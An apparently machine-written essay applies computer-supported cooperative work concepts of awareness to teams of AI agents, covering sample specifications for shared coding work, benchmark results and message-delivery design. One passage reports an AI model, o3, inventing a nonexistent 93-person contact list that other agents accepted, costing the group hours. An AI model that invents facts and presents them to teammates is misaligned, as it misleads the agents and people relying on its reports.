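# What an AI Agent Should Track About Its Teammates: Informal, Social and Group-Structural Awareness

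## Awareness in cooperative work, and the agent teams it might describe

Computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW) is the study of how people work together through computers and how software can help them. One of its central concepts is awareness, which is knowledge of a changing situation that a person keeps up to date by interacting with the situation while doing something else. CSCW researchers distinguish several kinds of awareness among colleagues. Informal awareness is knowing who is around and roughly what they are doing. Social awareness is knowing how another person stands in a conversation. Group-structural awareness is knowing who holds which role, and workspace awareness is knowing what others are doing to the shared work.

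Designers who put several AI agents on one job face a version of the same problem. Suppose one agent maintains a company's price table and another writes letters to customers that quote the prices. The letter agent can do its own job correctly and still send out wrong letters because the price agent was halfway through a change. Each agent needs to know at least whether the other is running, whether it has read the message about Friday's price change, which of them may approve a new price, and which rows the other is editing. These items match the four CSCW kinds of awareness fairly well, but it is less clear that a designer can build from the match, since the kinds began as a description of people in offices.

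### What people in one room pick up without effort

People who share a room learn a great deal about each other with almost no effort, for example by overhearing a phone call or noticing that a colleague has gone home. Rittenbruch and McEwan (2009), in *An Historical Reflection of Awareness in Collaboration*, trace research interest in this knowledge to a few workplace studies, most of which hardly used the word "awareness".

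In 1988 Kraut and colleagues studied whether 93 academic psychologists, who form 4,278 possible pairs, were more likely to write reports together if their offices were close. More than 80% of collaborations were between people on the same floor, and being on different floors reduced collaboration as much as being in different buildings. Part of the pattern arose because neighbours in a department tend to share research interests, but distance still had an effect after the researchers corrected for this. They attributed that effect to the frequent, unplanned, low-effort conversation that proximity allows.

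Heath and Luff's 1991 study of a London Underground control room showed the same thing at the scale of seconds. A line controller ran the trains while an information assistant sat alongside and made the announcements. When the controller telephoned someone to hold a train, the assistant announced the delay to passengers just from overhearing the call. Each also talked through tasks aloud so that the other could follow. A 1989 study of air traffic control by Harper and colleagues described controllers who wrote on paper strips, one for each aircraft. Anyone on the team could read the state of the airspace from the notes and the way the strips lay. The first computer system to replace the strips removed this shared view, and the system failed.

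In the mid-1980s, engineers at the research centre Xerox PARC tried to recreate the casual contact of working nearby by leaving video and audio links between offices and common rooms permanently on. This was the field's first "media space". By 1991, researchers at Xerox's European laboratory had concluded that such contact depends on people first knowing who is present, what they are doing and whether they are free. *Awareness and Coordination in Shared Workspaces* (Dourish and Bellotti, 1992), written at the same laboratory, defines awareness as "an understanding of the activities of others" that provides the context for one's own activity. Later authors have quoted this definition more than any other.

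*A Descriptive Framework of Workspace Awareness for Real-Time Groupware* (Gutwin and Greenberg, 2001) gives three reasons why so much of this is lost on a computer screen. Real-time groupware is software that lets several people work on the same thing at the same time. Screens and microphones convey only a fraction of what people perceive in a room. Actions in a digital workspace also produce fewer visible and audible signs than actions in a physical one. And groupware often fails to display even the information it has. This last problem is severe in agent teams. A file server may record every change to the price table, with the time and the account that made it, but the letter agent will see none of it unless someone has arranged to pass it on.

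### The four kinds

The division of awareness into kinds comes from a paper about screen design, *Awareness Through Fisheye Views in Relaxed-WYSIWIS Groupware* (Greenberg, Gutwin and Cockburn, 1996). "WYSIWIS" stands for "what you see is what I see", and the relaxed form lets the views differ. The paper presents a display for people who edit one document but have scrolled to different parts of it. The display magnifies the places where each person is working and shrinks the rest. Before describing it, the paper places the knowledge it conveys among "several overlapping types of awareness that people maintain when they work in a group".

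Informal awareness is the "general sense of who's around and what they are up to". For example, someone walking down a corridor sees that a colleague is in and on the phone, and probably shouldn't be disturbed. In a companion paper, *Using Distortion-Oriented Displays to Support Workspace Awareness*, Greenberg, Gutwin and Cockburn added where people are relative to oneself. For a software agent, informal awareness means knowing who is around, whether they are busy and what sort of thing they are doing.

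The 1996 definition of social awareness covers what a person knows about others in a conversation, including whether they are paying attention, their emotional state and their level of interest. People get this from nods, eye contact and murmurs of assent. For example, a project manager explaining a new deadline sees one listener frown and another look at a phone, and goes back over the point. Agents exchanging text have no faces to read, but it is still useful for them to know whether another party is paying attention, has understood, agrees or intends to act. A peer's level of interest in itself is of little use to a designer.

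Group-structural awareness is knowledge of a group's members, roles, responsibilities, status and authority. A new employee who learns that only the head of finance can sign contracts has gained some. Greenberg and colleagues also include the group's procedures and people's "positions on an issue", though the last fits poorly with status and roles. A colleague's long-standing opposition to outsourcing may well be part of the group's structure, but whether that colleague agrees with the current proposal is a fact about the conversation.

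The remaining kind, workspace awareness, is "up-to-the-minute knowledge about another person's interactions with the shared workspace". For example, one person at a planning board sees another reach for the cards in the March column. People need more of this knowledge for some tasks than for others. *Workspace Awareness for Groupware* (Gutwin and Greenberg, 1996) uses the example of a jigsaw puzzle, where it may help to know which part of the picture the others are working on but not which pieces they are holding.

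The original figure shows these four kinds as overlapping regions. If a colleague starts typing in the section of a report that the team has just assigned to her, her teammates can see at once that she is at her desk, that she has accepted the assignment and that the section is changing. A designer who expects each observation to fit under exactly one heading will therefore have trouble.

The shorter list of informal, social and group-structural awareness leaves out workspace awareness, the subject of the 1996 papers. Greenberg and colleagues gave the other three kinds a few lines each, mostly, it seems, to mark off their own subject. If the letter agent tracked only those three, it could learn that the price agent is running, has read the message about Friday and is entitled to change prices, but it would not know that half the table holds new prices and half holds old ones.

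The terms have also varied. In his 1997 doctoral thesis, Gutwin listed informal, structural, conversational and workspace awareness, replacing "social" with "conversational". According to Rittenbruch and McEwan, other authors use "social awareness" for what Gutwin called informal awareness. So if two teams promise "social awareness" in their agents, one may be building a list of who is online and the other a record of who has understood what.

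### Four characteristics, and the pilots they came from

A list of kinds says what the knowledge is about. It does not say how awareness differs from other knowledge, such as knowing how to write a letter. For this Gutwin and Greenberg listed four characteristics:

1. Awareness is knowledge about the state of an environment that has limits in time and space.
2. The environment changes, so the knowledge goes out of date and people have to maintain it.
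3. People maintain it by interacting with the environment and exploring it.
4. It is a secondary goal: the aim is to complete some task, and staying aware serves that aim.

Gutwin and Greenberg took these four from earlier work on awareness in general, by Endsley, Norman, and Adams and colleagues among others, not from the division into kinds. They argued that workspace awareness has them too, but made no such argument for group-structural awareness, where the fit is looser. Who may sign contracts can stay the same for years, and an employee can learn it from a handbook rather than through interaction. But Dourish and Bellotti noted that people who work together often renegotiate and swap roles as they go. In a team of agents where roles can change within the hour, knowledge of roles goes out of date quickly enough to count as awareness, whereas knowledge of a fixed permission is just knowledge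 of a rule.

Much of the earlier work concerned pilots. Military aviation researchers developed the concept of situation awareness, which Adams and colleagues defined as "the up-to-the minute cognizance required to operate or maintain a system", and others applied it to air traffic control and anaesthesiology. Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of the environment, comprehending what they mean for the task, and predicting how they will develop. The letter agent can fail at any of the three. It may not notice that the price file has changed. It may notice the change but not connect it with the letters it is writing. Or it may understand that prices are still changing but not foresee that letters finished today will be wrong when they arrive on Monday.

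Gutwin and Greenberg treated workspace awareness as a specialised form of situation awareness. A fighter pilot has more information than anyone can take in, whereas two people sorting slides on a table can keep up easily until groupware removes most of what they could see. The researchers therefore concentrated on the first two levels of situation awareness, on getting useful information to people in a form they can use.

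They limited their framework to groups of two to five people working at the same time on a flat, medium-sized surface such as a whiteboard, mostly making or arranging things. They declined to give "prescriptive rules and guidelines" because they held that the task and the group dictate what each application needs. Using the taxonomy as a specification for agents therefore goes beyond what they intended.

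### Agents, harnesses and principals

An AI agent here is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, for instance to edit a file or send a message. The harness is the software around the model that runs these tool calls and determines what text the model receives at each step. That text must fit in the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take in at once.

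This arrangement changes the awareness problem. An office worker overhears things while busy with something else, but a model receives only what the harness puts into its context window between steps. The price agent could rewrite the entire table between two of the letter agent's steps, and the letter agent would keep working from the copy it had read ten steps earlier. A designer can also make the opposite mistake and feed the agent a complete log of its teammates' actions, which overloads it, like the pilot.

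None of this implies that an agent has experiences. Dunin-Keplicz and Verbrugge (2006), who worked on teams of software agents well before language models, did call awareness "a limited form of consciousness", but in its minimal form they meant only the state of an agent's beliefs about itself, others and the environment. They divided awareness by whom the beliefs concern: the agent itself, other agents as individuals, or the group. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025) sorts agents more coarsely, by whether they can reason about their own tasks, about other agents' tasks, or about neither. These schemes are tidier than the CSCW kinds but help a designer less, because "beliefs about other agents" could include almost anything, while the CSCW kinds lead to specific questions a designer can answer, such as who may approve a price.

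Some recent work on language-model agents draws on the CSCW tradition. *CollabSim* (2026) uses it as the basis for controlled experiments on how well such agents collaborate. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) observes that most tests of collaborating agents have them take turns or follow an orchestrated workflow. These tests therefore leave out open coordination in a shared workspace, meaning the files, documents, boards or rooms that several parties can change. The paper names Collaborative Gym, a 2024 test environment by Shao and colleagues, as an exception. In Collaborative Gym, a person and an AI can talk, use tools and edit the same material without waiting for each other, which is close to the situation Gutwin and Greenberg studied.

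How much an agent must find out for itself depends heavily on who set up the team. In one common design, a single planner, often itself an agent, divides the job among workers and collects the results. The planner knows the members and their roles because it created them, and it can tell each worker what that worker needs to know. *A Framework to Manage the Complex Organisation of Collaborating* (2010), which deals with autonomous systems in large groups, holds that no member can keep track of everyone or needs to. Each has to know its own objectives and, depending on its role, those of its managers, subordinates or contacts in other sub-groups. A worker under a planner can manage with even less information, provided that the planner's information is correct.

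The situation is different when each agent is sent separately by its own principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Suppose the price agent works for the finance department and the letter agent for sales. They are peers, two agents in a shared workspace, and neither can read the other's instructions. Nobody has listed the team's members or said who gives way to whom. If the letter agent locks the price table to finish by Thursday, sales gets its letters but finance misses its deadline. Success in such a team has to mean joint success, in which the agents' combined work meets every principal's requirement. An agent that knows only its own task cannot tell whether the team is achieving this.

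Contact alone does not give such agents useful awareness. Carrigan, in *Why we need a machine sociology #4*, quotes a report by AI Digest, which set several models to work on shared goals with a group chat between them. While they were organising an event, OpenAI's model o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. The other agents agreed that it existed, and the group lost more than eight hours to it. Every agent knew what o3 had said about the list, but they also needed to know whether anyone had opened it.

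## Turning the categories into a specification

The four CSCW kinds of awareness are a taxonomy, but a builder needs a specification that defines what to make and how to check that it works. A list of who is online counts as informal awareness whether it is ten seconds or two hours old, and whether or not any agent reads it. So a designer who asks only for "informal awareness" has not yet set a requirement that an agent could fail to meet.

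In *Functional versus Conscious Awareness in CSCW-Systems*, Totter, Gross and Stary found that one can conclude little from such labels. They compared the kinds of awareness provided by ten types of groupware with 18 forms of awareness from the social sciences. The best systems covered ten of the 18. The comparison is a little unfair, because the builders may never have meant to provide most of these forms, but nobody can tell from a label alone which ones they did mean to provide.

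A small programming job shows what a specification has to settle. A program lists customers' names with a sorting function that puts every capital letter before every small one, so "Zoe" comes before "adam". Two developers each send an agent to change the program. Agent A must make the sorting case-insensitive, and agent B must add an option for descending order. Both will edit the line of code that calls the sorting function, and neither has seen the other's instructions.

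In Python, A's version of the line could be `sorted(names, key=str.lower)` and B's `sorted(names, reverse=descending)`. Each does what its own developer asked for. But if B saves its version over A's, the program goes back to putting capitals first, and A's developer loses the change. The line `sorted(names, key=str.lower, reverse=descending)` meets both requests.

The job follows the set-up of *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), in which two agents with separate requirements succeed only if their combined code meets both sets of requirements. Telling the builder of agent A to "provide workspace awareness of B" would be correct, but the builder would still have to guess what A should look at, how often, and how A should respond to what it sees.

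### The five parts of an entry

An awareness specification is a written list of what an agent must track about its teammates. Each line of the list is an entry with five parts:

1. The question that the entry answers.
2. The source of the answer, such as a file, a log or a message from the teammate.
3. The update rule, which fixes when the agent or its harness looks at the source again.
4. The decision that the answer can change.
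5. A test that the agent can fail.

Three of the parts have a close parallel in CSCW. Gutwin and Greenberg built their framework around what people keep track of in a shared workspace, how they gather that information and how they use it. The update rule follows from their point that awareness goes out of date. They wanted to describe awareness and help designers think about it, so they did not ask for a test with each item.

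TeamSCOPE, an early web system, is a good argument for writing down all five parts. In *Supporting Awareness among Virtual Teams in a Web-Based Collaborative System*, Jang, Steinfield and Pfaff (2000) describe how they built it for engineering students in different countries who worked on joint design projects and mostly never met. They drew four needs from the students' complaints: activity awareness ("what are they doing"), availability awareness ("when can I reach them"), process awareness ("where are we in the project"), and perspective awareness ("what are they thinking and why"). They then built features for each need, such as a file history that showed who had opened a document and a login display that showed who was online.

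The questions were clear, but the sources did not always contain the answers. Students could see that a distant teammate had downloaded their file, and they tended to infer too much from this. Only later exchanges showed whether the teammate had read the file carefully or understood it. The same mistake is easy to make with agents. A log entry showing that the harness put A's message into B's context window shows that B has received it, but a designer who wants to know whether B will keep A's change needs a different source.

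People also used the information differently. In one team, when the login display showed that the others were online, someone opened a chat to check that they were ready for the video meeting. Members of two other teams doubted that their distant teammates were working and used the activity records to check up on them. In one of these teams, they found that the others had ignored uploaded files until minutes before a meeting, which made the distrust worse. Frequent, detailed updates were less useful to several groups that had divided their work into nearly independent parts. The designer should leave out any entry whose answer could not change what the agent does next.

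A feature can also address a real need without meeting it. TeamSCOPE had a shared calendar because students had trouble keeping track of each other's deadlines, but students across the eight teams rated its usefulness at an average of 1.92 out of 5, compared with 3.92 for the shared file space. Eight student teams provide little evidence about calendars in general, and ratings are a weak test. A designer can test an agent better by setting up a situation in which the knowledge matters and observing what the agent does.

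### Rival lists

If the categories are meant to prompt a designer to write entries, together they should cover everything an agent needs to know. Comparing them with other researchers' lists is one way to look for gaps.

Carroll, Neale and colleagues distinguish three kinds of awareness in *Notification and Awareness*. Social awareness concerns the question "Who is around?", action awareness concerns "What is happening?", and activity awareness concerns "How are things going?" They use "activity" to mean a long joint effort towards a major goal, such as planning a town park. Activity awareness therefore includes knowing how shared plans change, how roles are assigned, and how tasks depend on each other.

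They added this third kind after watching a school project go wrong. Middle school and high school students were building and testing kites together over 26 weeks, using software called the Virtual School. It showed who was logged in and which pages someone was editing, and it recorded important actions. One week the two groups agreed to type everything in by Thursday so that they could finish together on Friday. Then the high school extended its deadline, and its students assumed the middle school had too, but the middle school teacher had never set a firm date. Neither group finished its part or told the other, and each felt that the other had not bothered.

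The software could show each group that the other's pages were unfinished, but not that the schedule had moved. Carroll and colleagues studied this one breakdown closely to form hypotheses, so their study can't show how often such breakdowns happen. It does show that a team can know who is present and what has changed on the page and still lack information it needs.

The lists match up roughly as follows.

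| What someone needs to know | Greenberg and colleagues | Carroll and colleagues | Jang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is around and reachable | Informal | Social | Availability |
| What others are doing to the shared work | Workspace | Action | Activity |
| What others think, understand or intend | Social | Partly social, partly activity | Perspective |
| Who holds which role | Group-structural | Activity | No separate need |
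| How the project stands against its plan | No separate kind | Activity | Process |

The bottom row shows a gap in the four CSCW kinds. Someone working down the four headings might never think to ask about deadlines. If A's developer plans to release the program tonight and B will not start until tomorrow, that is worth an entry. A designer could fit the missing items under the existing headings. A teammate's promise to finish by Thursday can go under social awareness, as something the teammate intends, and a rule that one task must wait for another can go under group-structural awareness, which includes a group's procedures.

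Overlap between the kinds does much less harm than a gap, because nobody tests for an item that isn't written down. When B saves a new version of the sorting call, the save can be the source for two entries, one on whether B is running and one on whether the line has changed, as long as each entry has its own test.

The lists also change over time. Carroll, Rosson and colleagues (2005), in *Awareness and teamwork in computer-supported collaborations*, divided activity awareness into four "facets": common ground, which people maintain by signalling and testing what they both know; communities of practice, the unspoken habits of people who do the same work; social capital, the goodwill from earlier cooperation; and human development, the skills people gain by tackling hard problems together. These facets may well explain why some long-lived teams cope better than others, but they are not much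 use as headings for a specification, because a harness can't look up something like goodwill before an edit.

The paper does warn, though, that groups often dwell on what all their members already know and fail to pool what only some of them know. In a team with lasting roles, giving everyone the same knowledge may be inefficient and could encourage members to second-guess each other. So a designer should not give every agent the same list. A needs to know that B is adding an argument to the sorting call, but probably has no use for B's notes on how the "descending" button should look.

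### Three meanings of "social awareness"

As the table shows, Carroll and colleagues, among others, use "social awareness" mainly for knowing who is around, while Greenberg and colleagues meant how someone stands in a conversation. Totter and colleagues took a third meaning from the social sciences. It has eight forms that combine our own point of view with another person's, such as suddenly noticing that someone is watching us.

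"Activity awareness" also varies in meaning. In TeamSCOPE it meant knowing what teammates were doing from day to day, which Carroll and colleagues call action awareness. Labels can also change when one author summarises another. Détienne's *Collaborative design* reports the three kinds in *Notification and Awareness* but calls the third "situation awareness", a term that Carroll and colleagues used for something narrower.

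Suppose one team of engineers builds the harness for agent A and another builds agent B's, and both have agreed that each agent "must maintain social awareness of its peers". A's engineers take this to mean knowing who is around, so they give A a list of running agents that refreshes every few seconds. B's engineers take it to mean attention and understanding, so they have B confirm every message it reads, though B reads messages only between tasks.

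A sends B a message asking it to keep the new case-insensitive setting. The list shows that B is running, so A makes its edit, reports success and stops. B is in the middle of a task and has not opened the message, so it saves its own version of the line and overwrites A's change. A's engineers can show that their list was accurate, and B's can show that B confirmed every message it read, so both teams did what they understood the agreement to require.

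Better definitions would help, but the engineers could also replace the term with two questions: "Is B running?" and "Has B confirmed that it will keep the case-insensitive setting?" They would then see that the list covers only the first. Détienne calls knowing who is around a "weak conception" of awareness because it concerns the social setting and not the joint work. But Détienne also notes that seeing someone is available can lead to an informal conversation that helps people coordinate. Similarly, an agent needs to know that B is running before it can usefully wait for B's reply. A needs both entries here, but its engineers wrote only the one that shows whether B is running.

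### Schmidt's criticism

Kjeld Schmidt, a CSCW researcher, raised a deeper objection in *The Problem with "Awareness"* (2002). Schmidt argued that awareness is always "somebody's being aware of some particular occurrence" as part of some kind of work, and does not exist on its own. Saying that a controller is aware therefore tells us almost nothing unless we also say what the controller is aware of.

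*Treacherous Ground* (Schmidt, 2016) took the argument further, saying that awareness is "not a distinct and researchable phenomenon". Schmidt admitted to having slipped in 2002 by still writing of "awareness practices", and borrowed a comparison from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who does a job well is not doing two things, the job and the doing-well, and it would be odd to set up a field of research on "well-ness". In the same way, people who keep an eye on their colleagues as they work are not doing their job plus a separate activity called awareness.

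Designers therefore need to study particular kinds of work. Schmidt discussed a study by Tenenberg, Roth and Socha of two programmers working together at a pair of screens. The study recorded where the programmers pointed and that they glanced at a display every second or two. Schmidt found that this was not enough to design from. A designer would need to know what the programmers were looking for and which parts of the code they treated as important. Accountants who glanced at a shared screen just as often would be looking for something else.

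Much of this criticism supports the form of entry set out above. Each entry must begin with a specific question, so it can't merely require A to be "aware of B". Schmidt is also right that the questions depend on the work. The agents on the sorting job need to know about changes to a function's arguments, while the letter agent needs to know which prices are new and when they take effect. A complete list for one job would be nearly useless for the other, so the criticism rules out a standard awareness specification that would suit any team of agents.

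Designers still need an account of awareness to start from. Without one, Gutwin and Greenberg write, they face "a blank slate for each new application" and have to work everything out again from their own experience. Schmidt accepted that research on awareness had a "rational motivation" in the problem of designing tools for small groups working together in real time.

The need for a checklist is, if anything, greater with agents. Schmidt observed that skilled workers learn what to watch for over months or years. Groupware designers can rely on that skill, so they can put more on the screen and let people pick out what matters. An agent's language model may have learned in training that a changed argument is important, but A still can't notice B's edit unless the harness shows it or A opens the file again. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance what the harness will show, or when A must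 look.

A checklist like this helps a designer ask questions but doesn't answer them. Gutwin and Greenberg likewise offered their framework as a vocabulary and a set of starting points, not as prescriptive rules. A designer can take each of the four kinds in turn, ask what facts of that kind could change this agent's next step, and add each answer to the specification. The designer should then go through the job from start to finish and look for anything the four kinds missed, such as a deadline.

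### A sample entry

For agent A, the heading of workspace awareness leads to the following entry.

| Part | Entry for agent A |
|---|---|
| Question | What has agent B changed in the sorting call since A last read it? |
| Source | The harness compares the current file in the shared workspace with the version A last read. |
| Update rule | The harness compares them just before each of A's edits to the file, and again before A reports that it has finished. |
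| Decision | If B has changed the call, A reads it again and writes a version that keeps B's change. If not, A edits the line as planned. |
| Test | A tester saves B's change after A has read the file and before A edits it. A passes only if the finished program sorts "adam", "bob" and "Zoe" in descending order as Zoe, bob, adam. |

The test fails if A has overwritten B's change, because the program then has no descending option. It also fails if A has kept B's change but lost its own, because the result is then bob, adam, Zoe. The designer should also run the job without B's change, to check that A doesn't stop and wait for a teammate who has done nothing.

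The update rule depends on A's actions, not a clock. A check every minute would interrupt A while it was busy elsewhere, and could still miss a change B saved ten seconds before A's edit. Even a check just before the edit leaves a small gap, because B might save between the check and A's save. The harness can close this gap by rejecting A's save if the file no longer matches the version A last read. A must then reread the file before trying again.

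The source also depends on how the developers set up the workspace. If each agent works on its own copy and someone merges the copies later, comparing versions of A's file will reveal nothing about B. The harness would need access to B's copy, or A would have to ask B. If neither is possible, the entry has no source, and the designer knows before the job begins that A will lack this information.

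When the test fails, the designer should check what the harness showed A. If B's change never reached A, the fault is in the source or the update rule. If A saw the change and overwrote it, checking more often won't help, and the designer should examine how A uses what it sees.

A could also pass the test and still lose its work. A makes its last check just before it reports that it has finished, and B may save an old version of the line an hour later. B therefore needs the same entry about A.

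## Informal awareness: which teammates exist, are active and can be reached

In the sorting job, agent A can ask B to keep the case-insensitive setting only if A knows that B exists, and asking helps only if B reads the message in time. Knowing that B exists and can be reached in time is part of informal awareness. CSCW researchers built several systems to give people this kind of knowledge about distant colleagues.

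### Portholes

Around 1990, Xerox had research laboratories in Palo Alto, California, and Cambridge, England, whose members shared interests but rarely dealt with each other. *Portholes* (Dourish and Bly, 1992) describes a system that filled a window on each person's screen with small still pictures from cameras in offices and common areas at both sites. The software replaced the pictures every few minutes. Clicking on a picture brought up the person's name, phone number and a button for sending an e-mail. In Cambridge, another button opened a one-way video view of the room for a few seconds.

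Twenty-two people used Portholes, ten in Palo Alto and twelve in Cambridge. Dourish and Bly sent a questionnaire to 15 of them, and 11 replied. All but one of the respondents had used the display at least a few times a day. Some checked whether a colleague was in before walking over. One saw that a colleague had a visitor and concluded there was no point in trying before lunch. People also talked about having "seen" someone who was on another continent. One Palo Alto researcher worked late on a dissertation so often that the Cambridge staff came to know how it was going.

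Dourish and Bly observed more informal contact between the sites, including some they thought would not have happened otherwise. However, they were studying their own system and had no comparison group. Some users doubted that the pictures were as recent as they looked, and there were also complaints that a full set took up nearly all of a 17-inch screen.

Gutwin, Greenberg and colleagues (2005), in *Supporting Informal Collaboration in Shared-Workspace Groupware*, cite a study of a research laboratory where 88% of conversations were not arranged beforehand and 21% began because one person saw another. They also note that instant messaging programs show whether people are present and available by marking them as offline, idle or busy. These marks are sometimes wrong, so people often start by sending just a name and a question mark to see if anyone answers.

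### What presence means for an agent

Much of what people liked about Portholes is of no use to an agent. Agent A does not need company on a Saturday. It does need to know whether it is worth trying to contact B now and, if not, when it would be. That comes down to three facts:

1. B exists.
2. B is running, waiting or finished.
3. B will next read its messages at a known point.

People seldom need to ask whether a colleague can be reached, because a busy colleague can still hear a knock on the door. But some harnesses show an agent its messages only when it asks for them. A waiting agent may be easier to reach than a running one if its harness restarts it whenever a message arrives. A finished agent may never run again. Agent A therefore learns less from "B is online" than a person would from the same status for a colleague.

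Some harnesses already show an agent which teammates exist, are active and can be reached. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, an agent can list the user's other sessions and send messages to them. Anthropic's *Cross-session messaging* explains that a working session receives a message between tool calls, while an idle session starts a new turn when the message arrives. If a session on another machine has lost its connection, the list marks it as offline, and messages to it arrive only after that machine reconnects. An agent can also ask to be notified once, when another session on the same machine next becomes idle or exits.

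Such records can still mislead. Lists of sessions on the same machine don't show which ones refuse all messages. Claude Code also holds some messages until a person approves them, and by default drops them after five minutes if nobody does. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, on teams with a lead agent, warns that after someone resumes a saved session, the lead may message teammates that no longer exist. Teammates also sometimes fail to mark a task as completed, which blocks every task that depends on it. A designer should therefore take an agent's status from the harness that runs it rather than from the agent's own reports, and should timestamp each record, which would also have helped the people who wondered how old the Portholes pictures were.

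### ParallACT: two agents, two requests, one program

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues), the source of the sorting job, tests how much it helps an agent to know about a peer. Its benchmark, ParallACT, has 155 tasks based on 11 open-source programs. In each task, one agent gets requirement A, a real request from an existing benchmark. The other gets requirement B, which the researchers or a language model wrote to look like an unrelated request from another developer.

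In the 85 contradictory tasks, both requirements change the same code. One task involves the function that checks variable names in Ansible, a program for automating computer administration. Agent A must make the rules stricter, and agent B must add an option that accepts names containing dots. A single function can do both, but the researchers confirmed that it can't be produced by pasting two separate solutions together or by merging them with Git, the standard tool for combining changes to code.

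In the 70 complementary tasks, the two agents' code has to fit together. For example, one agent must make Vuls, a security scanner, recognise a type of network switch, and the other must make it choose the right software labels for that switch, so neither agent's code passes the joint test alone.

The researchers gave one agent both requirements to find out what the models could do without needing to coordinate. In a variant, that agent had to delegate each requirement to a subagent. In the hand-off, the second agent started from the first agent's finished code. A longer version of the hand-off gave each agent two turns.

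In the remaining conditions, the two agents worked at the same time on separate copies:

- Unaware agents saw only their own requirement.
- Aware agents also read that another agent was working in the same repository on "a related requirement", and that they would not see its changes.
- With messaging, aware agents could write to each other and check for messages whenever they chose.
- Synchronised agents had the same channel, with instructions to exchange plans before starting, after each significant change and before finishing.
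- In the "communication oracle", each agent had a message channel and the full text of the other's requirement.

The researchers then combined the two copies in three ways, one of which used a language model to resolve conflicts. They counted a task as a joint success if any of the three results met both requirements.

They ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary tasks. They also ran three open-weight models, each in two harnesses, on all 155 tasks. The table gives joint success in per cent, with results averaged across the six combinations of open-weight model and harness.

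| Condition | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open-weight, contradictory | Open-weight, complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, both requirements | 62 | 86 | 60 | 72 |
| One agent delegating to two subagents | 58 | 77 | 46 | 59 |
| Hand-off, A then B | 54 | 77 | 60 | 71 |
| Two turns each, A first | 50 | 80 | 52 | 70 |
| Unaware | 16 | 57 | 19 | 53 |
| Aware | 26 | 60 | 19 | 58 |
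| Messaging, shared file | 20 | 63 | 24 | 66 |
| Messaging, separate inboxes | 30 | 69 | 23 | 61 |
| Synchronised, shared file | 22 | 71 | 27 | 64 |
| Synchronised, separate inboxes | 32 | 77 | 28 | 64 |
| Communication oracle | 56 | 83 | 48 | 71 |

The unaware agents' low scores do not mean that they were bad at programming. On the contradictory tasks, at least one of the two Opus agents met its own requirement 98% of the time. In 58% of the failures on these tasks across the parallel conditions, both halves worked separately but no combination of them did.

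Giving the agents the tests used to judge their work did not solve this either. With both requirements and the tests, a single Opus agent succeeded on 98% of contradictory tasks, while two unaware agents, each with the tests for its own requirement, succeeded on 38%. The averages for open-weight models were 96% and 32%.

### What knowing about a peer changed

Telling the agents about each other raised Opus's joint success on contradictory tasks from 16% to 26%, or five more tasks out of 50, but the difference was not statistically significant. The open-weight average stayed at 19%. The information would not help much because even a careful A can't infer that the sorting call will need a "descending" option just from knowing that somebody else is working on the program.

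The complementary results are a little more encouraging. Opus gained only one task out of 35, but the open-weight average rose from 53% to 58%. That rise was statistically significant across the six combinations together, though only two showed a significant gain on their own. The Vuls task is an example of how awareness might help. The unaware Opus agent with requirement B wrote its own code for recognising the switch, which clashed with its peer's. When the agents knew about each other, the combined program passed. Perhaps an agent that knows about a peer is more willing to leave part of a job undone, but one task isn't enough to establish that.

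Agents did much better on contradictory tasks in two conditions, and in both an agent learned what the other was doing. In the hand-off, the second Opus agent could read the first agent's finished code. Joint success reached 54%, with almost the same number of tokens (the units of text that models process) as two unaware agents used. In the communication oracle, joint success reached 56%, but the agents used more than twice as many tokens.

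The gain in the communication oracle may not come entirely from knowing the other requirement. The instructions in that condition also included a warning that both requirements had to hold after a merge, and a command that waited up to 90 seconds for a reply. The ordinary messaging instructions included neither. A fairer comparison would give the messaging agents the same warning and command.

The hand-off makes one agent wait for the other. This is tolerable with two agents, but in a queue of a hundred the last would wait for 99 others. The order can also affect results. The open-weight models averaged 60% on contradictory tasks when A went first and 46% when B did.

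### Messages that arrived too late

Opus's best result with messaging on contradictory tasks was only 32%, although a message channel should let agents find out what they need to know from each other. To see what went wrong, Mediratta and colleagues read the Opus agents' messages, including those from the communication oracle.

Messages between the agents went both ways in 94% of runs, and most agents sent their first message before editing anything. Outside the communication oracle, 88% of conversations on contradictory tasks and 76% on complementary tasks dealt with the code or interface that the two requirements shared. But recipients left about a third of the messages unread. Before their first edit, they had read only 21% of messages on contradictory tasks and 23% on complementary ones. The agents had to run a command to see new messages, and they did so mainly at the start and end of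 their work.

Another 29% of messages on contradictory tasks, and 27% on complementary ones, arrived after the recipient had finished. These presumably make up most of the messages that nobody read. Late messages are a failure of presence information, because the sender did not know that its peer had stopped. The "aware" condition told each agent that a peer existed and was at work, but not when the peer finished or would next check for messages. The poor results for awareness therefore provide little evidence about the second and third facts on the list above.

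Other experiments suggest that being able to reach teammates matters a good deal. *AgentRadio* (Ren, Zang and colleagues, 2026) had teams of four agents answer difficult questions about large programs. Agents either had to stop working to listen for messages or received them automatically between steps. With automatic delivery, teams answered 10.5 percentage points more of the questions using Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.3 more using DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the agents were not allowed to change the programs, so the experiment doesn't show that automatic delivery prevents conflicting edits.

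An agent can benefit from checking shared notes at the right moment even without knowing that it has a peer. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a shared store for notes. Two of the tasks were halves of one calculation. The instructions never mentioned other agents and described the store as if it were for the agent's own work.

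In all 50 runs with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at least one agent read an entry written by another. Without the instruction "check your workspace again before submitting", this happened in 1 of 50 runs, and a second, independently built version of the experiment gave the same result. The agents still looked at the store once at the beginning, when it was empty. The task made the useful entry easy to recognise, because it named the missing half of the calculation. In a large program, A might look at the right time and still not know which change concerned it.

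Reading messages promptly would not have solved every problem in ParallACT. The agents reached a concrete agreement in 59% of contradictory runs and 74% of complementary ones. But 61% of the contradictory runs with an agreement still ended in a merge conflict, so an agent also needs to know whether its peer will do what it agreed to.

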